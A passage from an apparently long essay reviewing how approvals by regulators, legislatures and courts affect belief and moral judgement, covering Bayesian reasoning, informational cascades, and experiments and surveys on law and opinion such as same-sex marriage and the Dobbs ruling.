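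Dharmapala and McAdams use a public smoking ban as an example. As with the red-light cameras, the reason people infer for a ban in restaurants determines whether that ban counts in favour of one in cars carrying children.

### News about what other people think

A law can also be evidence about public opinion. Nadler's *Expressive law and social norms* summarises the law professor Richard McAdams's theory, published in 2000, that people care what others think of them but often guess wrongly. In the mid-20th century, some white Americans in the segregated South privately came to doubt segregation but kept quiet because they thought almost everyone else supported it. Elected politicians have a strong interest in knowing what voters want, so a new law can correct such errors.

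Something like this seems to have happened in Britain during the Covid-19 pandemic. Galbiati and colleagues reported that after the government introduced lockdown measures, a much larger share of survey respondents believed that most other people approved of social distancing.

The theory assumes that people are unsure what others think, want others' approval, and see the law as reflecting majority opinion. Nadler expects little effect, or even backlash, where people distrust the government or where an issue is part of their group's identity, as gun ownership is for some Americans.

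By Bayes' rule, the approval here should make you more confident that A is popular. To conclude that A is acceptable, you also have to assume that the majority is usually right, which is another way the inference could go wrong. An unelected safety agency's approval is also much weaker evidence of public opinion than a statute is. People who treat a technical certificate as a sign that society has accepted something are probably reading too much into it.

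### When the approver would have said yes anyway

Suppose a lenient regulator passes 95% of acceptable measures and 90% of unacceptable ones. The likelihood ratio is now only 1.06. The regulator's approval should raise your belief in A from 50% to about 51%, and your belief in B from 40% to about 40.5%.

Such a regulator can still look good. If 90% of the proposals it receives are acceptable, just over 90% of those it approves will be too, and people who notice how rarely its approvals go wrong may credit it with careful scrutiny. To judge how careful it is, they would need to know what share of the bad proposals it rejected.

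In *Laws and Norms*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2025) give a theory of when a law can convey information. Each person in the model decides whether to do something that benefits others, such as not polluting. They weigh the personal burden against their concern for others, the effect on their reputation, and any legal reward or penalty. The lawmaker wants to maximise social welfare and knows something these people don't, such as how much harm pollution does. People try to infer that fact from the penalty the lawmaker chooses.

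Sometimes lawmakers who know different facts choose different penalties, so people can infer the facts from the law. But if every lawmaker would choose the same penalty whatever the facts, people learn nothing from the law, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. This happens, for example, when the hidden fact is how closely people watch and judge one another, because every lawmaker would like citizens to think their neighbours are watching, and none has more reason than another to send that message. The lenient regulator is close to this case, since it approves almost regardless of what it finds.

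When a law does convey information, what people learn from it depends on what they think the lawmaker knew. They could take a heavy penalty for pollution as a sign that pollution is very harmful, which would make considerate people more careful. They could also take it as a sign that most people will pollute if they can get away with it, which would make polluting less shameful. Bénabou and Tirole therefore conclude that, when penalties are costly to impose, a lawmaker who wants to signal serious harm should set heavier penalties than otherwise, and one who wants to signal that most people behave well should set lighter ones.

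Experimental evidence suggests that people do read rules this way. In a 2013 study by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele, which Bénabou and Tirole describe, pairs of players could face penalties for making too little effort. When the experimenter imposed the penalties without any information about past effort, players learned nothing about their partners and tried harder. When a well-meaning third party who had watched the previous round chose to impose them, players who had been working hard inferred from that choice that their partners probably hadn't been, and cut back.

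Bénabou and Tirole also extend the model to two activities, which brings it close to the question about A and B. If a government punishes tax evasion harshly, citizens may infer that people are generally selfish and become less willing to help their neighbours, although no law covers such help. The belief about people carries over from one activity to the other without anyone judging whether the two are alike.

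Their model concerns incentives, but we could apply it to approvals by treating the lifting of a ban as reducing a penalty to zero. If a regulator lifts a ban on scooters on cycle paths, you might infer that scooters do little harm among bicycles, or that riders are considerate. The second inference would also count in favour of allowing scooters on pavements, but the first might not. This is the problem of inferred justification again, except that everyone in the model reasons correctly about what the lawmaker knew, while real people may guess wrong.

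### Approvals that copy one another

Suppose a second regulator also allows scooters on cycle paths. If it did its own tests and has the same record as the first, your odds should triple again, to 9 to 1, and your belief in A should rise to 90%. But if it copies the first regulator, it would have approved A whether or not A was acceptable, so you should stay at 75%. Someone who mistakes the copy for an independent check will be too confident about A and will put B at 56% instead of 50%.

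Copying can be sensible for the regulator that does it. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) imagine people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private piece of evidence that is more likely to be right than wrong, and each can see earlier people's decisions but not their evidence.

Imagine the people are regulators in different countries, each with a test that gives the right answer 75% of the time. The first follows its own test. Suppose it approves. If the second regulator's test is also favourable, the second approves too. If the second test is unfavourable, the evidence is evenly balanced, and the model assumes the regulator tosses a coin. Once two have approved, the third should approve even if its own test is unfavourable, because the earlier decisions outweigh it. The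 fourth knows the third would have approved either way, so it learns nothing from that approval and is in the same position as the third. This is an informational cascade, in which people act the same way whatever their own evidence shows.

Like the first scooter regulator, a test that is right 75% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 3. If ten independent tests of this kind all came out favourable, you would be practically certain. But after a thousand approvals in a cascade, you should be only 81% confident, because every approval after the second is copied.

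The order of decisions can make this worse. If the first regulator is even slightly better informed than the others, the second should follow it, and all the approvals then depend on a single test. This is likely if other countries wait for the most respected agency to decide. The 2021 survey of this research mentions an old remedy from the Talmud, which records that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in order from least to most senior.

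Publishing evidence helps more. In the model with tests that are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate an 81% chance of settling on the right answer. Making an average of one extra test result public per thousand decisions raises that chance to 86%, and making ten public raises it to 98%. A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little new information can overturn it, so support for A that depends on copied approvals may collapse quickly.

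These results assume that people see only a yes or no and gain nothing from agreeing with others. They also assume that everyone understands the situation, so nobody in the model mistakes copied approvals for independent tests. The theory explains why approvals might accumulate without much evidence behind them, but the overconfidence has to come from observers who don't realise that many of the approvals are copies.

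The model also has everyone deciding the same question, whereas a slope involves a new one. Copying could still matter for B, because an agency considering scooters on roads might assume that the agency responsible for cycle paths had checked the brakes. If it hadn't, the public would see two approvals even though neither agency had tested the brakes.

### Refusals and silences

If the first regulator refuses to allow scooters on cycle paths, your odds on A should fall by a factor of seven, because it refuses 70% of unacceptable measures but only 10% of acceptable ones. Your belief in A then drops from 50% to 12.5%, and your belief in B from 40% to 25%. This regulator's refusals are stronger evidence than its approvals because it rarely refuses an acceptable measure.

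You can also check your reasoning by considering how you would have responded to a refusal. Before the decision, you should expect an approval 60% of the time and a refusal 40% of the time. Weighted by those chances, your two possible later beliefs average 50%, which is where you started. So if you would have dismissed a refusal as bureaucratic caution, you can't consistently treat an approval as good evidence.

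People can also read too much into refusals. The 2021 survey cites research by Zhang (2010) on patients waiting for a kidney transplant, who turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them had done so. They took the earlier refusals as evidence that something was wrong with the organ.

A regulator's silence about B can matter as much as its approval of A. The calculation that raised B to 50% assumed that the decision was evidence about B only because it was evidence about A. But suppose the regulator also considered roads and rejected them. If it judges B as reliably as it judges A, your belief in B should fall from 50% to 12.5%. Often you won't know whether it considered roads. If you think there was an even chance that it did, its approval of only cycle paths should bring your belief in B to about 39%, slightly below where it was before the decision. Someone who notices the approval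 but overlooks that it covered only cycle paths would still be at 50%.

### Trusting an approval for A but not for B

Deferring to an approval of A is reasonable if the approver shares your standards, examined what makes A acceptable or not, and would probably have refused a bad proposal. An approver can meet all these conditions without having examined B. The regulator may know a great deal about cycle paths but never have studied what happens when a lorry overtakes a scooter.

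The conditions of the approval may also be part of what made A acceptable. If the regulator allowed scooters on cycle paths only with a low speed limit, its decision is weak evidence that faster scooters are acceptable anywhere. The same tests might even have persuaded it that the limit was necessary.

B may also require more confidence than A, because a mistake would do more harm. Suppose that wrongly allowing scooters on cycle paths would do twice as much harm as rightly allowing them would do good. You should then support A if you are more than 67% confident that it is acceptable, and the regulator's approval has raised your confidence to 75%. If the harm from wrongly allowing scooters on roads would be four times the benefit of rightly allowing them there, you need to be more than 80% confident in B. You are 50% confident in B, and even certainty about A would raise that only to 60%,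 so no approval of A could justify B without separate evidence about roads.

People who forget an approval's limits may correctly conclude that scooters on cycle paths are 75% likely to be acceptable, then apply the same figure to scooters in general. People can avoid this mistake when the limit is easy to see. For example, a broken centre line on a mountain road is official permission to overtake, and drivers reasonably rely on it, but they don't take it as evidence that overtaking is safe around the next bend, where the line is solid.

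## Experiments on whether legal status changes moral judgement

Experimenters can describe the same act to different people, tell some that it is illegal and others that it isn't, and ask how wrong it is. This can separate the law's influence from that of the campaigns, speeches and news coverage around it.

Psychologists have been testing whether legal status changes moral judgement since the 1960s. In Britain, Nigel Walker and Michael Argyle reported in 1964 that learning whether an act was a crime made little difference to people's moral judgement of it. In 1967 Leonard Berkowitz and Walker found that students' judgements shifted somewhat towards the law, but shifted further when the students heard what their peers thought. Newer experiments find the shift towards the law more consistently, though researchers disagree about what causes it.

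### The same act with a different label

*Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes four experiments that Kara-Yakoubian ran with Jonathan Fugelsang and Alexander Walker on a total of 1,053 people. Participants in Canada read ten scenarios set in invented countries, involving acts such as burning the national flag, using a racial slur, hunting deer or abandoning a shopping cart. The researchers labelled each act either illegal or "not illegal". Participants then rated how wrong the act was, from 1 to 7, and how moral the person was.

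In every experiment, people thought the same act was more wrong when it was illegal, and they thought worse of the person who did it. In the first experiment, all 228 participants saw both the "legal" and "illegal" labels, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. But in the second, each of the 250 participants saw only one kind of label, and the effect remained.

To test whether participants were objecting to disobedience rather than to the act, the researchers told some people in the second experiment that the person had broken the law unintentionally. Participants judged deliberate law-breakers most harshly, but they judged unintentional ones more harshly than people who had broken no law, so disobedience explains only part of the effect.

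Another experiment, with 321 participants, also varied what local residents thought of the act. On McAdams's theory, a law changes minds by revealing what other people think. Many of these participants had just read what other people thought, so the law gave them no new information about that, yet it still affected their judgements. When the law and local opinion conflicted, however, the effect of legality was no longer significant. A law passed before the public agrees with it conflicts with opinion in much the same way, so it may do little to change minds.

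The invented countries kept participants from relying on most of what they knew about real laws, although Kara-Yakoubian notes that people may have brought their own associations to the countries. Participants also had little besides the legal label on which to base their judgements, so the label probably had more influence than it would in a debate people have followed for years.

Legal information can also change what people believe about the facts. Bregant, Caruso and Shaw (2019) found that telling people the punishment for an act affects how harmful they judge it to have been. This resembles Volokh's peyote example, in which someone infers from a ban that the drug is dangerous. Earlier research had shown the reverse effect, that people rely heavily on harm when they choose a punishment.

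### Permission compared with silence

"Not illegal" means only that no law forbids the act. Comparing "illegal" with "not illegal" is the right test if a legislature is lifting a ban. But if an authority approves something that no law had dealt with before, such as a new kind of machine, the relevant comparison is between explicit permission and no law at all, and few experiments make that comparison.

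*It's not right but it's permitted* (Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal, 2017) tested whether an act's legal status changes how people judge it morally. It gave 660 online participants dilemmas in which someone could commit a fairly small moral wrong to prevent a larger harm. The text either said the act was legal, said it was illegal and carried four years in jail, or didn't mention the law. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers meant stronger condemnation, the average was 3.35 when the act was legal, 3.90 when the law wasn't mentioned and 4.37 when the act was illegal. Compared with not mentioning the law, saying the act was legal reduced condemnation about as much as saying it was illegal increased it.

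This result is less certain for two reasons. The differences were clear when ratings were compared by participant, but when they were compared by dilemma, the gap between the legal version and the version that didn't mention the law was not significant, so the effect of permission may depend on the story. Each participant also saw all three versions of a dilemma, which made the purpose of the study easy to guess.

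Leaving out the act's legal status may not be neutral either, because participants who read about someone committing a wrong for the greater good may assume that it is illegal. Learning that it is legal would then correct that assumption, and their opinion of the act might improve for that reason alone. A cleaner test would compare an act that a legislature had debated and authorised with one that participants knew no law covered.

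Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal also varied the wording of the question. Legal status accounted for 1.5% to 1.8% of the variation in ratings when they asked whether the act was wrong, blameworthy or unacceptable, but 3.1% when they asked whether it was impermissible. People probably take "permissible" to be partly about the law. Some of what researchers record as a change in moral judgement may therefore be participants repeating what they have just read about the law.

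That caution applies to *Law and moral order* (2018), which reports four studies of how legal outcomes affect the "moral permissibility" of ethically questionable behaviour. The researchers varied the legal outcome, and participants judged the conduct more permissible after an exoneration or a decision to close the case without charges than after a conviction or an indictment.

More surprisingly, it largely made no difference whether a court had exonerated the person or the authorities had simply closed the case, or whether the person had been tried or only accused. Participants apparently gave a closed case about the same weight as a verdict, even though prosecutors may close a case because they lack evidence, which is little reason to think the conduct was acceptable. A body that tests a system and raises no objection has likewise said almost nothing about whether the system is acceptable.

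Two of the four studies also included a control group that received no legal information. How the other participants' judgements differed from this group's depended on the issue, so the studies don't show whether, in general, official approval makes people more accepting or official disapproval makes them less so.

In *The influence of the legislative and judicial branches on moral judgment* (2022), participants rated ethically dubious behaviour that either the legislature or a court had permitted or prohibited. They judged the behaviour more moral when the legislature had permitted it than when it had prohibited it, and courts had a similar influence. This fits Volokh's impression that people treat a court's decision as a judgement about what is proper, even when the court has decided something narrower. But the study again compared permission with prohibition, so it doesn't show that permission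 makes behaviour seem more moral than it would if neither branch had addressed it.

The researchers concluded that both branches influence moral judgement by changing what people see as normal. But the same participants rated both social acceptability and morality, so it is difficult to tell which judgement affects the other. The Canadian experiment suggests otherwise, since the law made a difference even to people who already knew the local norm.

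### What happens at a legal limit

Experiments with imaginary laws may not reveal much about the laws people live under. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2021) therefore studied real British laws that set a numerical limit. For example, a shopkeeper may sell alcohol to a customer aged 18 years and one month, but not to one aged 17 years and 11 months. The two sales must be about equally harmful, so if people approve of the second much less, the law is very likely the reason.

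The main experiment had 1,248 participants, including students and members of the general public. Each person judged only one version of each situation, so nobody compared cases on both sides of the same limit. They answered on a four-point scale from "very appropriate" to "very inappropriate", which the researchers converted to numbers from +1 to −1, making each step about 0.67.

| Situation | Just legal | Just illegal | Drop in average rating, by sample |
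|---|---|---|---|
| Age of consent | One month above the limit | One month below | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Selling alcohol to a young customer | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Undeclared cash at customs | €100 below the limit | €100 above | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Driving after drinking (blood alcohol) | 0.079% | 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Speed on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

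For the first three laws, an act's rating fell by more than a full step on the scale when it crossed the limit. The effect was weaker for the driving laws, and among students the drop for speeding was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the general tendency to disapprove more of higher speeds.

Participants might have marked whatever was illegal as inappropriate, so Lane and colleagues took several precautions. They told participants that an act may be appropriate even if it is illegal, and used the opening questions to train them to separate the two ideas. One of these questions described someone driving very slowly and safely without a seat belt. The researchers also offered some participants money for predicting how others would judge the act, and asked another group for their own opinions without a reward. The drops were similar in both groups.

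In a further experiment with 1,554 people, they checked whether any memorable number would have the same effect. The stories mentioned a proposed limit, such as a 75 mph speed limit backed by a petition or a blood alcohol limit backed by a panel of scientists. Ratings didn't fall at the proposed limits as they did at the legal ones. Expert advice apparently didn't have the same effect as a law, at least when it was a single line in a story.

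Lane and colleagues favour the explanation that people who knowingly break a law reveal something about themselves. In their model, the law conveys no information about the act itself. A shopkeeper who sells alcohol to a 17-year-old is willing to risk a penalty for a small profit, which makes others think the shopkeeper cares less about doing harm. In another experiment, with 2,767 people, ratings of a person's honesty, trustworthiness and altruism also dropped at the legal limit. The model also fits the weaker results for driving, because participants thought that drivers were more likely to break those laws by accident and that the police would find it harder to measure the offence accurately.

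If this is right, the is-ought heuristic isn't needed to explain why legalising an act makes it look better. Once the act is legal, people can do it without showing disregard for the law, so doing it reveals less about their character. The first link would hold, but this explanation gives no reason to expect the second, because step B is still illegal and doing it still shows disregard for the law.

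Lane and colleagues measured only the drop at the limit, but they note that a law may also change how people see acts somewhat beyond it. For instance, many people think 74 mph is acceptable when the limit is 70, but might not if the limit were 65. Similarly, raising the limit to 75 could make 79 seem acceptable. That would be a small attitude-altering slope, which their experiment wasn't designed to detect.

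The finding that laws shift norms has held up well in larger samples. The version that Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) published in the *American Economic Review* used about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the finding with around 4,000 people, and found little evidence that the effect differs by gender or race.

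### Rulings on obscenity

In a 2014 experiment, Daniel Chen and Susan Yeh tested how people react to news of real court decisions. They hired data-entry workers to type up newspaper summaries of obscenity cases, and randomly assigned each worker summaries of either liberal or conservative rulings. Workers who typed up the liberal rulings generally became more liberal about sexual matters and thought community standards were more liberal too. Religious workers became more conservative, although they also came to see the community as more liberal.

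The religious workers' backlash shows that people can understand a ruling as a sign of where society is heading and still reject it. An average over all the workers would hide this backlash. It also fits Volokh's expectation that people with a settled system of beliefs will defer less, although he predicted that they would be harder to move, and these workers moved the other way.

In related work, Chen and Yeh used the fact that American federal appeals courts assign judges to cases at random. Some judges are more likely than others to favour free speech in obscenity cases, so chance partly determines which regions get liberal precedents. Sexual attitudes became more liberal where the courts had issued more liberal rulings, and existing local opinion can't easily explain the difference because the judges were randomly assigned. But a liberal ruling also makes sexual material easier to sell,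 and people may have changed their minds after seeing more of it, without thinking about the court. The data-entry experiment avoids this problem because the workers encountered only the news.

### Support for what already exists

A law might gain support after it passes simply because it exists. Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall use the term "existence bias" for the tendency to treat something's existence as evidence that it is good. Longevity bias is the related tendency to think better of a practice the longer it has lasted.

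Crandall and colleagues applied the idea to torture. *Effectiveness framing and attitudes toward torture* (2013), a post on a researcher's blog, summarises their finding that people accepted torture more readily when told that American soldiers had already been using it than when it was presented as new. Participants could believe this without believing that a court or legislature had approved the practice, because soldiers can act without legal approval.

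The bias isn't always unreasonable. If people usually abandon practices that work badly, a practice's survival is some evidence in its favour, and longer survival is better evidence. But this holds only if people would have noticed the harm and been able to stop it, which is doubtful for something done in secret to prisoners.

Existence bias, the tendency to favour whatever already exists, is a rival explanation of the first link in an attitude-altering slope. Support for a new law could rise over the years because people have got used to it, whatever they think of the legislature that passed it. The bias also gives a reason to doubt the second link. Once step A is in place, people who favour existing arrangements should defend A and resist B, because B is new.

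*Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) strengthens this doubt by arguing that the two biases depend on how much a person resists change. In a reanalysis of earlier data, it was the Americans who identified more strongly as Republican who favoured a long-standing practice. If the people most inclined to accept A because it exists are also the most reluctant to change anything, they will be hard to persuade to support B.

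### Does trust in the lawmaker matter?

The experiments offer little support for Volokh's expectation that people defer less to laws they distrust, although a calculation with likelihood ratios implies that they should. Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues told some of the 254 participants in one experiment that a democratically elected government had made the laws, and told others that a totalitarian government had made them without giving citizens any say. Illegality made acts seem more wrong in both cases. In *Law and moral order*, legal outcomes influenced people whether or not they regarded the legal system as legitimate. Lane and colleagues again found drops at the legal limits when they repeated their experiment with 248 students in China, which they chose because the rule of law is weaker there than in Britain.

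Volokh was thinking of a law that the public sees as a favour to a special interest, which none of these experiments quite tests. A person can distrust such a law while respecting the legal system as a whole. Even a totalitarian government's laws may also be a fair guide to some questions. Dictatorships ban theft and assault as democracies do, so participants who learned that an act was illegal might sensibly have inferred that it was harmful. In a more direct test, participants would be told that the company that profits from a rule had paid for the campaign to pass it.

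Still, if people were weighing the lawmaker's record, a regime that ignores its citizens should have noticeably less influence. Other explanations fit better. In three of the four Canadian experiments, legality had a larger effect on people who saw respect for authority as a moral virtue. That is close to Bryce's suggestion that people like to think well of what they have to obey. Lane's explanation also fits, because breaking a dictator's law is also risky, and observers may draw conclusions about the sort of person who takes that risk.

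One result does suggest that people treat law as evidence. *The influence of the legislative and judicial branches on moral judgment* found that legislatures and courts had less influence when they disagreed with each other. People who use them as sources of information would respond this way, as patients do when two doctors disagree. But a habit of obedience might produce the same result, because it would be unclear whom to obey.

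### From one case to the next

Almost all of these experiments test only the first link, by measuring what people think of the act that the law covers. To test the second link, researchers would have to randomly assign people to be told that an authority had approved step A, refused it or not yet considered it, and then ask them about both A and B. They should also ask what justification people infer.

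Little research has tested whether legal status changes moral judgement. Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, found only a few lines of empirical research on the psychology of slippery slope thinking. The most relevant is by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), who proposed in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* that accepting one case shifts the boundary of a category, so similar cases seem to belong in it too. Most everyday categories have no exact definition, and people judge a new case by its resemblance to cases they already know. If you learn that a vet considers a 10 kg dog underweight, you will probably think the same of a similar dog that weighs 10.5 kg.

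Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) first reported their experiment on Areas of Outstanding Natural Beauty in *The Slippery Slope Argument*. Participants read that the Finnish government had refused this status to areas with 114 and 149 species of large animals and granted it to areas with 224 and 259. They then learned of one more approval and were asked whether an area with 179 species qualified. When the extra approval went to an area with 218 species, none of the 15 participants said yes. When it went to an area with 194, 11 of 15 did.

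Thirty other participants judged a slippery slope argument about the same areas. A housing association had no great objection to protecting the first area, but warned that this would lead the government to protect the area with 179 species too. Participants found the warning more convincing when the first area had 194 species (average rating 4.0) than when it had 218 (2.6). The 194-species case was also the one in which other participants had actually slipped.

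Different people made these two sets of decisions. *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (Corner, 2008) describes a second version in which the same forty students judged the area with 179 species twice, first after hearing about the approval at 218 and then after hearing about the approval at 194. A minority said yes the first time, and half did the second time. Everyone who said yes the first time did so again, which suggests that those who switched to yes weren't changing their answers merely because the experimenter had asked again.

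Participants could have answered this way without making a mistake. Suppose they assumed that the government had a fixed cut-off and that every value between the known refusals and approvals was equally likely. After an approval at 218, the cut-off could be anywhere between 149 and 218, so the chance that 179 is enough is 30/69, or 43%. After an approval at 194, the chance is 30/45, or 67%. A sensible person who had to answer yes or no would say no in the first case and yes in the second, as most participants did.

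But participants in the conservation experiment were working out where the government's boundary lay, not whether the area deserved protection, so the experiment doesn't show that an approval changes anyone's view of B. A person could correctly predict that officials will approve B next and still think B is a terrible idea. With moral questions, people can also disagree about which cases are similar. Cannabis and cocaine, for example, are both recreational drugs but differ in most other ways.

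Other parts of this research examine what makes a slippery slope argument persuasive, not whether the slope is real. In the 2006 paper, Corner and colleagues gave 60 students arguments on subjects such as voluntary euthanasia and identity cards. The students found the arguments stronger when the bad outcome was more likely and when it was worse. Corner takes this as an answer to Enoch, who thought people would be unable to tell good slippery slope arguments from bad ones. It is only a partial answer, because the students read about the probabilities in the materials, whereas voters have to estimate them from what campaigners say.

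In the conservation experiment, the government's approval of one area made people more willing to include the next, whereas in the British study of legal limits, participants' approval of an act fell sharply as soon as it passed the limit. The likely reason for the difference is that British participants knew exactly where the limit was, while the Finnish government never announced one. If it had said that areas with at least 190 species qualify, approving an area with 194 would have given nobody a reason to include one with 179. Category boundaries should therefore shift most easily when an authority decides case by case and leaves people to guess the rule, as courts often do, and least easily when it states a limit that people remember.

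## Public opinion after real laws changed

When opinion moves towards a law after it passes, the law may have changed people's minds, or opinion may already have been shifting and helped bring the law about. Random assignment rules out the second explanation in experiments, but legislatures and courts often approve things that are already gaining support, and that support might have kept growing without their approval.

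American support for abortion rights rose by about six percentage points between 1972 and 1973, the year of *Roe v. Wade*, according to figures that Volokh cites. Support had been rising by about three points a year since 1965, so the earlier trend, rather than deference to the Supreme Court, could account for half the increase. After 1973, support stayed roughly level for a few years.

Attitudes to homosexuality also changed long before marriage law did. The share of Americans who called it "not wrong at all" rose from 11% in 1973 to 33% in 2002, and no state let same-sex couples marry until 2004. Younger people replaced older ones, and many individuals changed their minds. Surveys that use a new sample each time consistently show that opinion moved fast, but *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* points out that they do little to explain why.

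Researchers can better estimate a law's effect on opinion by comparing places that changed their law with places that didn't. Suppose support for a measure grows by 2 points a year in two neighbouring states. One state passes the measure, and support there then grows by 4 points a year. In the other, which passes nothing, it grows by 3. A before-and-after comparison of the first state alone would put the law's effect at 2 points a year. Subtracting the 1-point increase in the other state's growth rate reduces the estimate to 1 point a year. That estimate could still be wrong if the first state passed the measure because its voters were about to change their minds faster.

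The other main method is to interview people just before and just after a decision, when little else has had time to change. This works best if people don't know the date in advance. It can detect only quick effects, though, so it can't test Volokh's argument that people forget the limits of a law over the years.

### Same-sex marriage in the states

American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times between 2004 and 2015, so researchers could compare them. Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues (2019) used 949,664 responses to Project Implicit, a website where volunteers test their biases, and 10,870 from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019) reports that anti-gay bias was falling or stable before legalisation and fell at roughly double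 the earlier rate afterwards.

Fifteen states had not legalised same-sex marriage by June 2015, when the Supreme Court required every state to allow it in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Bias had been falling in those states too, but it rose after the ruling. In *Same-Sex Marriage Legalization Actually Changed Americans' Level of Bias*, Hehman suggested to Sloat that residents felt the ruling didn't reflect the will of local people. He expected the reaction to be temporary.

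That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Courts, including federal ones, had also brought same-sex marriage to many of the other 35 states, sometimes against the wishes of local politicians. The 15 states were also among the more conservative, so their residents might have reacted badly to any national victory for gay rights. The comparison can't separate the effect of who made the decision from the effect of what the states were already like.

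The cause of the faster fall in bias elsewhere is also somewhat uncertain. Hehman says there is some evidence that the laws caused it, but that falling bias may also have helped bring about the laws. Project Implicit's visitors choose to take part, so the kind of person who visits could change when gay rights are in the news. The election survey has a more representative sample, but the researchers had only its 2008, 2012 and 2016 rounds, so it is hard to tell exactly when opinion changed.

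*Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, by Flores and Barclay, avoids the problem of changing samples by following the same people around the time of the Supreme Court's 2013 decisions on same-sex marriage. According to GayCalgary's report on the study, 47% of initial opponents changed their minds in states that legalised same-sex marriage between November 2012 and July 2013, compared with 24% in states where it remained illegal.

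In states where the law didn't change, 24% of opponents still became supporters. Looking only at the newly legal states would therefore have made the law seem responsible for all of the 47% who switched there. Some of the switching is probably noise, because people who are unsure give different answers on different days, and someone who starts as an opponent can only move toward support. But that noise should be similar in both groups of states, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between them.

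*Do Laws Shape Attitudes?* (Aksoy, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) found similar evidence in Europe, using surveys from 2002 to 2016 to compare countries that recognised same-sex relationships in different years. Attitudes to sexual minorities improved after recognition, but not before it. Views on other social issues didn't change in the same way, which suggests that these countries weren't simply becoming more liberal about everything, and that approval on one subject doesn't automatically spread to others.

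Researchers disagree about whose attitudes the laws change. *Do Laws Shape Attitudes?* found effects across demographic groups, with larger effects among more conservative groups in some countries. But *Effects of Same-Sex Legislation on Attitudes toward Homosexuality*, which used the World Values Survey from 1989 to 2014 and included countries outside Europe, found that the laws affected only people who were already generally supportive. If the second result is right, a law may strengthen existing support without persuading many other people, and a later, larger step will face the same opponents as before.

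Most of these studies measure how people feel about gay men and lesbians, which is broader than approval of the marriage law, so they are slightly more informative about the second link than they first appear. Volokh thought that legalising same-sex marriage could strengthen support for laws against discrimination by employers and landlords, partly by weakening the argument that tradition justifies treating gay people differently. Someone who feels warmer towards gay people because of a marriage law may well support such a measure next. But people could also feel warmer and still think that a religious landlord should be free to choose tenants.

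### What people think others think

Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck (2017) measured people's own opinions separately from their beliefs about what others thought. Their first study had more than 1,600 participants, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some read that experts thought the Supreme Court was very likely to rule for same-sex marriage, and others read that such a ruling was very unlikely. Those who read that a favourable ruling was likely were more supportive themselves and believed that other Americans were more supportive.

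The Supreme Court's real ruling on same-sex marriage had a narrower effect. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015. After the ruling, participants thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes didn't change. A separate dataset, which sampled different people at each point, showed the same pattern.

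The experiment changed personal attitudes but the real ruling didn't, possibly because participants in the experiment answered questions just after reading a single article, whereas the later surveys reached people who had heard about the case for months. Another reason, Tankard says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, is that personal opinions are tied to other views, such as religious ones, that keep them from changing.

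The 2015 result fits McAdams's theory that a law reveals what other people think. But people might have learned this from the rainbow flags and wedding photographs that followed the ruling rather than from the ruling itself. Paluck and her colleagues raise this possibility in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*. Researchers can't tell from a survey whether people are following the Court or other people when both favor the same view.

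In 2022, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* ended the constitutional right to abortion, although most Americans supported legal abortion. Someone had leaked a draft on 2 May, nearly eight weeks before the ruling. Clark, Paluck and colleagues surveyed people about the Court and its upcoming cases in April, then again after the leak and after the ruling. They used both a panel of the same respondents and new national samples, and reported the results in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*.

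After the ruling, people's estimates of the share of their fellow citizens who supported legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points in the panel and 2.0 in the fresh samples. Clark and colleagues attribute this to coverage of the public reaction. They found 21 polls on abortion from around that time, and news organisations covered only the 20 that showed strong support for abortion rights. Personal views on whether abortion should be legal didn't change in the panel, and in the fresh samples they moved 2.6 points away from the Court's position.

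So a decision can shift beliefs about public opinion in either direction, depending on how the public visibly responds. This complicates the attitude-altering slope argument, because approval of step A could make step B look less popular. Approval of A could also lead to B without changing anyone's mind about B. People who privately favour B may start saying so after learning that others agree, which would make support appear to grow, and politicians may notice.

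The Court had some influence on narrower questions. After the leak, support for overturning *Roe* rose by 3.0 points in the panel and 6.4 points in the fresh samples, mostly because Republicans moved towards the Court's position. People can evidently change their view of what the Constitution requires without changing their view of abortion.

Respondents also seem to have been influenced by a number from the case. *Dobbs* concerned a Mississippi law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy. When Clark and colleagues asked at what week a fetus is "viable, that is, a human life", the average answer fell after the ruling from just above 15 weeks to just below it. Medically, viability begins later, at around 23 or 24 weeks, and the question treated viability and being a human life as the same thing, so many respondents probably had no firm answer. Volokh expected law to have the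 most influence on people without firm views. Respondents did not need to trust the Court to be influenced by the number, since Democrats' answers fell as well, although their rating of the Court's legitimacy had dropped by about 11 points since April.

### When a change takes effect

In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin looked at a later moment, when an already known decision takes effect. Laurin argues that people rationalize what they can't change, and do so more once it takes effect.

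Her three studies are described in Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018).

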